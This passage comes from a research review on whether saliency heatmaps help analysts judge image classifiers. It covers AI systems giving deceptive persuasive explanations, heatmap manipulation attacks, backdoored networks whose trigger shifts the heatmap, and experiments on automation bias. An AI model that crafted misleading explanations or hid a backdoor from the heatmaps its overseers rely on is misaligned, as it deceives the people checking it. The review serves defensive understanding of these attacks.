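Two further findings bear on why heatmaps sometimes help. People spent about as long on faces they got right as on faces they got wrong, which counts against the idea that looking longer is enough, although the tool made everyone spend at least ten seconds. They also marked the eyes, mouth and nose whether they were right or wrong, so they were searching where a face usually holds information. Accuracy depended far more on which generator made the face than on any help people received. They caught over 90% of the fakes from the easiest generator and about 25% from the hardest. They judged the hardest generator's faces to be real more often than they judged actual photographs to be real.

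People's ability to spot fakes without help varies widely. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites recent studies of text, images and mixed media in which people did only slightly better than guessing. By contrast, participants in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) recognised 84.7% of the generated portraits and 85.7% of the real ones. Participants in their fifties averaged 71.8%, and those in their sixties 65.9%. If a heatmap seems useless when tested with one generator and one group of people, they may already have been spotting most of the fakes without it, or they may have been unable to see anything at the marked spot.

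Some evidence favours showing explanations. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) cites two earlier studies as showing that explanations help people detect deepfakes (images, sound or video faked by software). But at least one of them, by Lai and Tan, dealt with fake written reviews, according to Nguyen and colleagues, so its result may not carry over to images. *ASAP* (2026) describes a tool for browsing a detector's evidence on many generated images, which participants rated highly. One participant noticed that the detector had found signs of fakery in the background of an image but none in the horse. This is the AI-focused use again, and high ratings don't show that such a user would overrule the detector when it was wrong about a single image.

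When a photograph has been altered, an automated detector may be a less independent check on the analyst than it seems. *Saliency* also means how much something stands out to the eye, and *Exploring Saliency Bias in Manipulation Detection* (2024) found that both people and detection networks locate an altered region more easily when it stands out. Both are therefore likely to miss a launcher erased from a patch of plain forest, and the detector's clean result would then support the analyst's mistake.

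Deception was also common in all these experiments. Two thirds of the labels were wrong in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues and by Folke and colleagues, and two thirds of the faces were fake in the test by Boyd and colleagues. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, found that people detect fewer deepfake videos when fakes are rare, viewing time is short, video quality is low, or their attention is divided. An analyst working through a day's imagery may meet all these conditions at once.

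### Explanations made to mislead

An opponent with access to the tool might leave the image and the label alone and change only the explanation. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested this with over 200 people and written explanations from a language model. The attacker could change how the model argued for a wrong answer, but not the question, the answer or the model's accuracy. People reported almost the same trust in wrong answers with these crafted explanations as in right answers with ordinary ones. The most effective explanations imitated an expert, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning suited to the field. People were most vulnerable on hard questions, and younger, less educated and more trusting participants were more easily misled.

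Fan and colleagues measured trust mainly through ratings, which can differ from what people accept, but other experiments had similar results. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) bases its conclusion on an experiment in which people rated the accuracy of statements with the help of feedback that was sometimes deceptive. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) found that misleading explanations could lead domain experts to trust a biased model, so subject knowledge does not guarantee protection.

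*Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) comes closest to studying heatmaps. The researchers altered Grad-CAM explanations of a text classifier, and these fooled their 200 participants. They also found that software can detect inconsistencies in such explanations using basic information about the model and no knowledge of the subject.

All four experiments used text or other non-image material. The nearest equivalents for images are the random blotches Chu and colleagues laid over faces and the maps of conspicuous objects Nguyen and colleagues used, neither of which was designed to persuade. A heatmap contains less argument than a paragraph, so it may persuade less. It also gives the analyst less to check, because she can't look up a red patch the way she can look up a false citation.

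## Whether the heatmap can be believed when the classifier is fooled

A heatmap can mislead an analyst because the method that produces it depends too little on the classifier, or because an opponent has manipulated it. An agency can test for the first problem before it buys a tool. Whether an opponent can manipulate the heatmap depends on what they can access.

### Scrambling the network

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, the internal numbers adjusted during training. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, working back from the layer nearest the output to the first, and recomputed the heatmaps as they went. If a heatmap looks the same after all the weights have been replaced, it can't be showing anything the network learned.

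Heatmaps from Grad-CAM and plain gradients changed. Guided Backpropagation heatmaps did not change at any stage, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM.

Integrated gradients, the method used in the experiments with faces and retinas, was also tested on a photograph of a small bird, a junco. The bird's shape was still visible in the heatmap after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the heatmap also shows whether each pixel counts for or against the label, and those signs lost all relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The shape survives because the method multiplies a pixel's gradients by the pixel's value (less a neutral starting value), so the bird's outline appears in the heatmap whatever the network does. Someone glancing at the heatmap would see a bird and assume that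 the network had found it.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled "7". Their networks memorised the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Grad-CAM's heatmaps broke into disconnected pieces, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit's strokes. The researchers compare it to an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without any training and produces strikingly similar images. Guided Backpropagation also did best on the automatic scores in the experiment by Kares and colleagues, so an agency that chose an explanation method by those scores could end up with something close to an outline drawing.

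Grad-CAM passed the test, but less clearly on one measure, structural similarity. By that measure, its heatmaps from before and after the network was randomized were about as similar as those of the two methods that failed, perhaps because smooth blobs on a coarse grid look rather alike. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test result also depends on the images. Its experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, heatmaps from trained networks marked that object and looked quite different from a random network's, and even Guided Backpropagation passed.

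The agency should therefore run the test on its own classifier and kind of image, which requires getting the classifier's weights from the supplier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the same tests to programs that both label an object and draw a box around it, as the tool in the clearing does.

### Which cue the network used

A heatmap can depend on the network and still mislead people about what the network relied on. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017; not the team behind HIVE) tested this with networks whose cues they could check. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word written on it as a caption. For one network the caption always matched the picture, and for the others they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. A network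 could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, so they tested each one on photographs without captions to find out which it used. For cabs, all four relied more on the picture.

Fifty online workers then looked at heatmaps from one of the networks, four images at a time, and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. The heatmaps came from integrated gradients or from SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of many slightly noisy copies of an image. The workers identified the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They thought the caption had mattered more when they saw the cab heatmaps from the network trained on matching captions. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one type of heatmap pointed people to the right cue, the other type did not.

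Nobody had attacked these networks. But the paper was introducing a rival kind of explanation, and it did not test Grad-CAM, which helped people in the snow test by Colin and colleagues. The task was also harder than spotting snow, because both cues were in every picture and people had to judge which one influenced the network more. An analyst who wants to know whether the classifier responded to a launch tube or to its shadow faces this harder kind of task.

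The 52% could mean that the heatmaps were wrong or that people misread good ones. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, separated these possibilities by making heatmaps whose accuracy they controlled. Their 200 participants saw curves instead of pictures, so they couldn't rely on recognising an object. Each curve wandered at random, with an added peak or dip in one stretch that covered 15% of its length. A simulated AI that was always right classified each curve by whether that stretch held a peak or a dip. One group saw heatmaps that marked the correct stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped that stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

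| Overlap with the true stretch | Predictions that were right | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing gives 50%, so a heatmap that was 30% off was nearly useless, and one that was 45% off was not measurably worse. The study was too small to show whether the drop from 100% to 85% was real. Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants scored near chance, while others did very well.

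People noticed the faults much less than their poor predictions would suggest. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% still agreed, although each group's predictions were little better than chance. Analysts may therefore not complain about a misplaced heatmap, even when it no longer gives them any useful information.

The launcher in the clearing is two and a half Grad-CAM cells long, so a heatmap shifted one cell along its length would still overlap it by 60%. The analyst has the advantage of seeing both the vehicle and the highlighted patch slipping off it. But Baer and colleagues' experiment had no group without heatmaps and no wrong AI answers, so it shows how a faulty heatmap affects understanding and can't show whether it makes people accept errors.

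### Moving the patch while the label stays

An opponent who can alter the image file can move the heatmap without changing the label. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) made changes too small for people to notice to 512 photographs that a network had labelled correctly. In one example the network still labelled a truck "trailer truck", but the heatmaps from all three methods they tested moved to a cloud above it. Explanations based on training images were fragile too. After one alteration, the network labelled a sunflower correctly with more confidence than before, but the training images that had supposedly influenced it most were now pink and red roses.

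Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker who alters an image can choose its new heatmap. They gave a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat, and made another heatmap display a sentence about its own manipulation. In 100 trials for each of six explanation methods, the label never changed and the network's scores barely changed.

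This is useful to an opponent whose real launcher the classifier has labelled correctly. If the red patch sits on the trees, an analyst who follows the usual advice about heatmaps will distrust the label and may reject it. The opponent can exploit this underreliance to get the launcher overlooked without fooling the classifier.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the weakness with geometry. Imagine all the versions of an image that get exactly the same score as points on a surface. The gradient, from which these heatmaps come, points straight out of the surface at the spot where the image lies. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it keeps the score the same but turns the gradient a long way. They prove a limit on how far the heatmap can change:

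$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $p_0$ is the original image, $p$ is the altered one, $h$ is the gradient heatmap scaled to a standard length, and $d_g$ is the distance between the two images along the surface. $C$ is a constant that depends on the network, and $\beta$ describes how sharply the surface can bend. Ordinary networks have creases, where $\beta$ is infinite, so the formula sets no limit for them.

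In both experiments the attackers needed the network itself, including its weights. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an attack that needs only the heatmaps and the network's output probabilities. An agency that circulates heatmaps with its reports, or lets partners run images through its tool, may be revealing the information such an attack requires.

These tests used photographs of everyday things, so it is uncertain how far the results carry over to overhead images. Ghorbani and colleagues found tiny images harder to attack than large ones, and argue that fragility grows with the number of pixels. A vehicle forty pixels long may therefore be harder to attack, although an opponent could also alter the clearing around it. They also found that after random changes to the pixels, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most highlighted pixels remained in that group,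 though the heatmap kept its overall shape. Radar images have a heavy random grain called speckle, so pixel-level heatmaps might differ between two passes over the same scene even with no opponent involved.

### A false label with a sensible heatmap

The experiment by Folke and colleagues suggested that heatmaps can make people doubt a network that has misread an image, but this depends on the heatmap looking odd. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, found that an ordinary adversarial image can produce a heatmap quite unlike that of the original photograph, which reveals the attack. They then looked for alterations that fooled both the network and the heatmap method. The network mislabelled the resulting images, but their heatmaps closely resembled those of the originals.

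The attack worked on four kinds of heatmap method, including class activation maps, and on a classifier for skin cancer. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full access to the classifier and the heatmap method. They note that someone who can only send images to a classifier may be able to train an imitation of it and develop the attack on that. They attribute the weakness to the heatmap capturing only part of what drives the label, which makes it possible for an attacker to fool both the classifier and the heatmap method.

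An opponent who only wants the launcher labeled a "crane" might not need such an elaborate attack, since a heatmap on the vehicle would look plausible for either label.

More opponents can paint a tarpaulin than can edit an agency's satellite images. The nearest laboratory equivalent is an adversarial patch, a visible pattern that changes the classifier's label when pasted into a picture. According to *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018), Grad-CAM highlights an ordinary patch very strongly. This favours heatmaps, since an analyst who saw a tarpaulin highlighted in red would know where to look. But the paper also presents patches that suppress the highlighting at their own location, so the heatmap no longer shows the cause of the error. Such a patch would be harder to use on the ground than in an image file, because it would have to keep working under changing light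 and viewing angles.

### Tampering with the classifier

A supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, can make heatmaps misleading by changing the network without altering the images. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer who discovers that his income-prediction model relies on race and sex and alters it so that a regulator's heatmaps no longer show this. They retrained three standard image networks to produce wrong heatmaps for almost every image while labelling the images nearly as accurately as before. In one version, Grad-CAM highlighted the border of the image whatever the image showed.

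| Network | Labels right before | Labels right after | Heatmaps that moved to the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

In another version, they swapped the heatmaps for two objects in the same picture, so that the heatmap for "African elephant" marked a fire engine. The swap worked on two of the three networks.

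The new heatmaps would be accurate if the retraining had changed what the networks relied on. To test this on one altered network, Heo and colleagues removed pixels in the order of importance given by the old heatmaps. The score fell just as it had before the retraining, so the network was still using the same parts of the image. Removing pixels in the order given by the new heatmaps lowered the score less than removing them at random.

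Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test, which shows that a heatmap depends on the model's weights. Heo and colleagues still fooled Grad-CAM by changing those weights, so passing the test does not protect against an attacker who controls them.

A tampered network can also behave normally until a particular mark, known as a trigger, appears in the image. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes networks in which the trigger changes the label and moves the heatmap elsewhere to distract the viewer. The attack succeeded fully against Grad-CAM. An agency that tested such a network only on ordinary images would see nothing wrong.

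*DiffGradCAM* (2025) traces one weakness of Grad-CAM to its use of a single label's raw score. Suppose the raw scores are 5 for "launcher" and 2 each for "crane" and "lorry", which gives "launcher" 91%. If the network adds 10 to all three scores whenever it detects trees in the corner, "launcher" still gets 91%, because the percentages depend only on the differences between scores. But the trees have raised the launcher score, so Grad-CAM colours them red. *DiffGradCAM* proposes a heatmap based on the network's full decision, which should be unaffected by an addition that all the labels share. The tests included networks trained to produce misleading heatmaps.

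### What the defences can do

Dombrowski and colleagues used their formula to design a defence. They compute the heatmap from a copy of the network with its creases rounded off, which lowers $\beta$, and leave the original network to assign the label. This largely restored the original heatmaps, and it takes one pass forward and back through the network, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. An attacker who knows about the rounding can attack the rounded copy directly, but with less success. SmoothGrad's averaging also helps against tampered networks. To fool it convincingly, Heo and colleagues had to accept a loss of about 10 percentage points in top-five accuracy, which counts a label as right if it is among the network's five highest-ranked. Their other attacks lowered accuracy by about one point.

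*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) aims for guarantees against the strongest possible alteration of a given size. Its definition of an attack assumes that the label stays the same, so such a guarantee protects an analyst from a displaced heatmap on a correct label, but not from a false label with a plausible heatmap.

Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing different types of heatmap, because an image altered to fool one type rarely fools the others. Disagreement between the heatmaps would then be a warning. The comparison works less well when the classifier itself has been tampered with. Heo and colleagues trained VGG19 to swap the heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a label's score back through the layers. Grad-CAM's heatmaps were also swapped on 96.5% of the images, so the two methods would have agreed and both been wrong.

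False alarms are the larger problem. In the caption experiment, the two types of heatmap gave people conflicting impressions of networks that nobody had tampered with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opponent has altered 10 of 1,000 images, and that two methods disagree on 9 of those 10 and on 20% of the rest. Analysts would get warnings on 207 images, 198 of them unaltered, and would soon start ignoring the warnings. An agency would have to measure how often its methods disagree on unaltered images before using disagreement as a warning.

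### Why a decoy needs none of this

A heatmap is computed from the same image and the same network as the label, so it adds no new information about what is on the ground. An analyst who treats the two as separate pieces of evidence is counting the same evidence twice. If something about the image has misled the network, the heatmap describes how the misled network responded. Ghorbani and colleagues make a related point about their own attacks. They attribute the fragility to the network rather than the heatmap methods, because each heatmap correctly measured how the network responded to the image it was given.

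An opponent with a plywood launcher needs no access to the network, its weights or the image file, because a faithful heatmap marks the decoy's tube and chassis. Bayes' rule, in the form of odds, gives the value of that heatmap to the analyst:

$$\frac{P(\text{launcher} \mid \text{map})}{P(\text{decoy} \mid \text{map})} = \frac{P(\text{map} \mid \text{launcher})}{P(\text{map} \mid \text{decoy})} \times \frac{P(\text{launcher})}{P(\text{decoy})}$$

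In the earlier example, a heatmap on the vehicle was slightly useful against ordinary errors. With a good decoy, the heatmap falls on the vehicle as often as it does with a real launcher, so the middle fraction is 1 and the heatmap does not change the odds.

None of the defences would detect the problem. The method passes the randomisation test, rounding off the network leaves the heatmap in place, and different methods agree, because they all correctly show what the classifier responded to. Baer and colleagues observe that an explanation can be right about the model and wrong about the task. They have in mind a model that has learned a spurious pattern, but the same thing happens here, where the model has learned a good pattern and finds it on a fake object. A more faithful explanation may even make matters worse, much as mostly correct explanations misled doctors in the X-ray experiment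 by Kayser and colleagues.

A heatmap could in principle still help with decoys by showing which parts of the vehicle the classifier ignored. If only the tube is red, the analyst knows the wheels and cab contributed nothing to the label, and she can examine them herself. Grad-CAM is too coarse for this. Pixel-level methods have the resolution, but some of them still outlined the bird after the network's learned weights were replaced with random ones.

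## Evidence from nuclear safeguards, mine hunting and target recognition

Nuclear inspectors search images for things that somebody may want to hide, so their work is closer to intelligence imagery analysis than reading X-rays is. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, a task known as safeguards. It can use images such as news photographs, surveillance footage and satellite pictures. Operators who hunt for mines in sonar images and analysts who look for military vehicles also search cluttered pictures for a few objects, and a program can mark the likely ones for them.

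A team at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, studied what people do in such searches when the program's marks are wrong. Almost all of the team's published results concern marks shown without any explanation, so the participants were in something like the prediction-only condition. Their mistakes show how much room there is for a heatmap to help.

The IAEA's safeguards department has said that it has zero tolerance for missed targets in some uses of machine learning, according to *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues. They point out that neither programs nor analysts will ever be perfect, so the agency needs to know how the errors of one affect the other.

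### Searching for a perfect T

Most of the experiments used a simple puzzle, long established in psychology, for studying visual search. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with it. Each image shows ten grey letter shapes on a cloudy grey background. The target is a T, turned in any direction, with its crossbar exactly in the centre. The other shapes have an off-centre crossbar and look a little like an L. Online workers judged whether the target was present in each of 120 images, 72 of which contained it.

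In the first experiment, 37 people worked without help. They got 80.2% of the images right and found about 74% of the Ts. In the other four experiments, people also saw blue boxes that supposedly came from a machine learning program, with a warning that the program might not always be right. It could go wrong in three ways:

- a false alarm, with a box round an L in an image that has no T
- a missed target, with no box in an image that has a T
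- a misplaced box, with a box round an L while the T is somewhere else in the image.

The researchers drew the boxes by hand. A real program makes its mistakes on particular kinds of image, so an experimenter can't tell whether people went wrong because of the box or because the image was hard. Hand-drawn boxes avoid this problem but make the test less realistic, because the errors fell on images that were no harder than the rest, whereas an opponent deliberately picks hard cases.

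### Better boxes, less checking

In the second experiment, 208 workers with good records on the site saw boxes that were correct on between 50% and 95% of the images. The three kinds of error were equally common. The last column of the table, calculated from the experiment's design, gives the score of someone who never looks at the letters and answers "present" if there is a box and "absent" if there isn't. That person is right whenever the program is right, and also when the box is misplaced, because those images do contain a T.

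| Images on which the program was correct | People's accuracy | Accuracy from following the boxes blindly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 67% |
| 60% | 88% | 73% |
| 70% | 91% | 80% |
| 80% | 93% | 87% |
| 90% | 96% | 93% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% |

People scored higher with more accurate boxes, and even boxes that were wrong half the time seemed to help. But their advantage over someone who blindly followed the program shrank as the boxes improved, from 20 points with the worst program to none with the best.

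Part of the gap between the 80% scored by people without boxes and the 87% scored by people with them may come from who took part. The 37 people without boxes came from the general pool of workers, while the 208 with boxes had a special qualification. The last two experiments used the general pool and the same images as the second. In them, people with a program that was right 70% of the time scored between 80% and 86%, depending on their instructions, which is at best a few points above the score without boxes. With a program that was right 90% of the time, they scored between 91% and 94%, compared with 93% if they had followed it blindly.

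Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, draw two lessons from these results for safeguards. Developers should release a good program early rather than chase the last few points of accuracy. People who use a very accurate program have to stay alert, because they are more likely to overlook its rare errors. The two lessons are in tension, since each improvement makes the program more accurate but leads people to check it less. The drop in checking is a greater concern for an agency with an active opponent, because the opponent decides how often errors occur.

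In the third experiment, people who wrongly accepted a false alarm had answered faster than people who rejected it, so they had probably not looked closely at the letter in the box. When all the program's errors were false alarms, five people accepted all or nearly all of them if the program was right 70% of the time, and eleven did if it was right 90% of the time.

The averages also hide how differently people behaved. In the fourth experiment, one group had instructions to do their best on every image, and a program that was right 70% of the time. They rejected 41% of the false alarms on average, with a standard deviation of 48 points. If the average share is $p$, the standard deviation can't be larger than

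$$\sqrt{p(1-p)} = \sqrt{0.41 \times 0.59} \approx 0.49$$

and it reaches that limit only if 41% of the people reject every false alarm and the rest reject none. So the group must have consisted almost entirely of people who checked the boxes and people who didn't. If analysts divide in the same way, an agency's average overreliance could describe none of them.

Among people whose program was right only half the time, those who later overestimated its accuracy had answered correctly on 67.0% of the images where it made errors, compared with 85.0% for those who estimated its accuracy correctly. Overestimating the program may have led people to miss its errors, in which case telling analysts how often a program is wrong might help. But people who overlooked errors would also be more likely to think the program was good, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

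### The errors that leave nothing to look at

People noticed false alarms much more often than missed targets. The table gives the results of the second experiment, in which experienced workers saw a mix of errors, and some results of the third, in which ordinary workers each saw only one kind of error.

| Program correct | False alarms rejected (experienced) | Missed targets found (experienced) | False alarms rejected (ordinary) | Missed targets found (ordinary) |
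|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 66% | 78% | 48% |
| 80% | 97% | 67% | 74% | 43% |
| 90% | 89% | 52% | 64% | 37% |

Some of these figures rest on few images, since each person in the second experiment saw only four errors of each kind at the 90% level, but the direction of the effect is the same throughout. Matzen and colleagues attribute it to the extra work of finding a missed target, which requires searching the whole picture, whereas rejecting a false alarm only requires looking at the shape in the box.

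The boxes also seem to have made people worse at searching. Without them, people overlooked about 26% of the Ts. With boxes from a program that was right 90% of the time, the experienced workers overlooked 48% of the unmarked Ts, even though they were probably better at the task to begin with. When the program missed a target in the third experiment, people took about as long to answer wrongly as to answer correctly. This suggests that many had searched and failed, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

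Heatmaps offer little help with missed launchers, because analysts usually don't get a heatmap for a launcher the program left unmarked. A tool could still compute a "launcher" heatmap for the whole image to show where the program responded weakly, but heatmaps hardly helped people with missed objects in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*.

Deception can produce an error similar to a misplaced box. Suppose an opponent parks a decoy in the open and hides the real launcher under trees a hundred metres away. The program marks the decoy, and the analyst reports a launcher at the site. That answer would be scored as correct in the letter experiments, but it would be wrong for someone choosing where to aim.

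### Do instructions help?

The experiments with doctors did not establish whether an instruction to look again might work as well as a heatmap. The Sandia team did not compare the two, but it tested instructions alone. In the fourth experiment, with 303 participants, one group read that the most important part of the task was to categorise every image correctly. A second group read that it was to categorise the images with a T correctly, and a third read the same about the images without a T.

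People in the third group found more of the targets that the programs missed. With programs that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, they found 51%, 36% and 38% of these targets, compared with 28%, 20% and 30% in the group told to get everything right. Matzen and colleagues think the third group's instruction led people to recheck the images without a box to make sure they were empty. People in the third group also took longer to give wrong answers on these images, which fits that explanation.

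The fifth experiment warned 300 people about the program's errors. One group read that the program might miss a T, that this was the most concerning kind of error, and that they should look out for it. They found 30%, 31% and 32% of the missed targets, hardly more than people with no such warning. People given a general warning to look out for any errors did somewhat better, finding 35%, 35% and 41%. The instructions seem to differ in whether they gave people a definite task, such as "make sure the empty images are empty", or left them to work out how to "watch out for misses".

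Even with the best instruction, people found at most about half of the unmarked Ts, while unaided people found three quarters. The participants were online workers who were paid two dollars for the session and got no feedback on their answers. Trained analysts may follow instructions more faithfully, but they often don't learn whether they were right either.

### A heat map as a pointer

The Sandia team tried heat maps once, to show where the program had found something. In the experiment that Gastelum (2020) presented, people searched for the same T with a mark in one of five styles: a box, a heat map, a mask over the shape, a histogram, or a sentence such as "The target is in the top left quadrant". The researchers again made up the marks without using a network, so, unlike a saliency map, the heat map could not show what had driven an output. Gastelum treated explanation as a separate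 matter and left it for later work.

Marks drawn on the picture helped more than marks beside it. Matzen and colleagues later chose boxes for their experiments because their earlier study had found that people did better with boxes than with other kinds of mark. A red patch is therefore probably not the best way to direct an analyst's eye to a vehicle, so the reason for showing one has to be what it reveals about the classifier.

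Gastelum also gives results by type of output, for all the displays taken together.

| What the mark did | Accuracy without a mark | Accuracy with a mark | Time without a mark | Time with a mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the T | 74% | over 90% | 4.3 s | under 2.9 s |
| Missed the T | 74% | 75% | about the same | about the same |
| Marked an L, with no T present | about the same | about the same | 5.85 s | 6.2 s |
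| Marked an L, with a T elsewhere | 71% | 68% | 4.3 s | 4.9 s |

The times are for correct answers. Only the misplaced mark made people less accurate. Slides from another of Gastelum's talks that year give the unaided accuracy for that row as 74%, which would make the loss six points instead of three. People were no less accurate when the program missed a target, unlike in the later experiments. The program in the 2020 test performed poorly overall, so people may have learned not to rely on it.

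Gastelum and colleagues report that the team later tested the quality of machine learning explanations, among other things, but they give no result for it in their account of the main findings.

### Experts and novices looking for cooling towers

To get closer to real safeguards work, the team replaced the letters with photographs of real structures. The target was a hyperboloid cooling tower, the wide concrete kind with a narrow waist found at many power stations. The other images showed windmills, smokestacks, or steam with no visible source. People either had no help or saw boxes that were right 80% of the time.

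Online workers did worse on cooling towers than on letters. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the program's false alarms lowered people's accuracy on letters only when the program was at its most accurate. On cooling towers, false alarms lowered it when the program was right 80% of the time. *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML* (Gastelum, Divis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the program's output made people less accurate overall on images without a cooling tower, although it made them more accurate on letters.

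The team suspected that the workers didn't know what a cooling tower looks like. Anyone can see whether a crossbar is centred, but someone who isn't sure whether a squat chimney is a cooling tower may rely on the box. So the researchers gave the same task to a small number of nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia.

Correct boxes helped both novices and experts, and the novices gained the most from correctly marked towers. Wrong outputs made the novices less accurate than they were with no help, but the experts did no worse. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues also report in *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* that on the hardest images, novices relied on the program more than experts did.

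This is the most encouraging result for an agency that employs trained analysts, but it comes from what the researchers call a small case study. With so few experts, average accuracy could appear unchanged despite a moderate loss. The idea that wrong outputs don't affect experts also fits poorly with another result. The experts became more accurate on empty images when the program correctly left them unmarked, so they must have taken the missing box as a sign that there was no tower. They should then have been more likely to overlook a tower when the program missed it. The results show no such loss, possibly because there were so few experts.

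Matzen (2022), in *When Does Seeing Become Believing*, says that wrong outputs did not harm the experts, "just like in T&L task", but the team's other reports describe clear harm from missed letters. The two groups may be alike in how they handled false alarms, which both the experts and the people searching for letters could dismiss by looking inside the box.

Gastelum and colleagues expect safeguards experts to behave more like novices when they meet unfamiliar equipment. A launcher specialist could do the same with a new type of vehicle or a kind of decoy she hasn't seen. The photographs are also much easier to read than the satellite image of the clearing, which shows the vehicle as a small shape with little detail or colour. An analyst who would recognise the vehicle at once from the road may be unsure what it is from above. Divis, Howell and colleagues (2022) conclude in *The Cognitive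 Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* that the effects of a program's errors need to be tested in the setting where people will use it, especially when the targets are vague.

These experiments did not involve deliberate deception. The cooling towers were real, and the researchers chose the wrong boxes to balance the experiment. Among experts who have worked with heatmaps, doctors remain the closest comparison to imagery analysts. The Sandia results are useful mainly for understanding what happens before any explanation appears.

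### Where to set the threshold

A program marks an object when the object's score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed targets but increases false alarms. Gastelum and colleagues recommend a low threshold for safeguards, because people can reject a false alarm by looking at it but usually can't recover a missed target.

In an example with invented counts, 50 of 1,000 images contain a launcher. With a high threshold, the program misses 10 launchers and raises 20 false alarms. With a low one, it misses 4 and raises 120. If analysts did as well as the experienced letter-searchers whose program was right 80% of the time, they would find 67% of the missed launchers and reject 97% of the false alarms. With the high threshold, they would still miss about 3.3 launchers and report 0.6 that aren't there. With the low threshold, they would miss 1.3 and report 3.6 that aren't there.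 The low threshold would help them find two more launchers, but they would also make three more false reports and have about 100 more boxes to check.

The recommendation to lower the threshold still holds for an agency worried about camouflage, even when there are decoys. Analysts can't reject a good decoy by looking inside the box, but it scores as high as a real launcher, so a strict threshold would let it through too. The extra marks from a lower threshold would mostly be on things that look only a little like launchers, such as lorries and sheds, but could also include some badly hidden launchers.

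A low threshold has two weaknesses. An opponent who knows about it can scatter cheap, half-convincing objects to fill the analysts' screens. Too many false alarms can also do harm, even when each is easy to dismiss. Matzen and colleagues cite an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which people monitored a system while doing another task. Frequent false alarms slowed them down and hurt their performance more than missed events did, because they had to check every alert. An analyst who also has reports to write is in a similar position.

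The mix of errors may also affect alertness. In Matzen and colleagues' third experiment, with a program that was right 90% of the time, people rejected 89% of the false alarms when these made up two thirds of the errors, and 50% when they made up one third. They also found more of the missed targets when false alarms were more common (44% against 26%), though that difference could be chance. Frequent, obvious mistakes might keep people checking. But with a program that was right 70% of the time, people rejected a smaller share of the false alarms when these were more common (58% against 69%), so it would be rash to design a tool around this effect.

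All these rates come from tests in which more than half of the images contained a target. Real targets are rarer, and Matzen and colleagues note from earlier research that people overlook rare things more often. The analysts in the example, with one launcher in 20 images, would probably miss targets more often than the letter-searchers did.

### Right about the picture, wrong about the event

Gastelum (2020), in *Deep Learning Models are Only As Good as Their Users*, separates three questions that a single accuracy figure combines. Does the program recognise the signature, the visible sign it was built to find, such as a cooling tower emitting steam? Does the signature indicate the event, such as the plant running? Does the person interpret the program's output correctly, including when that output is wrong?

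A saliency map can give evidence of whether the program has found the signature, but, as with a decoy, it can't show whether the signature still means what it usually means. If the operators of an idle plant made steam rise from its tower, the program would correctly detect the steam and the heatmap would highlight it. An expert would see the steam too, and would need other evidence, such as a heat reading of the cooling water, to find out that the reactor was off.

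## Choosing what to show the analyst, and when

An agency that buys a classifier has to decide what analysts see next to each label and when they see it. The published official rules on explainable AI do not require a heatmap for every image, so the agency can choose.

### What the official documents require

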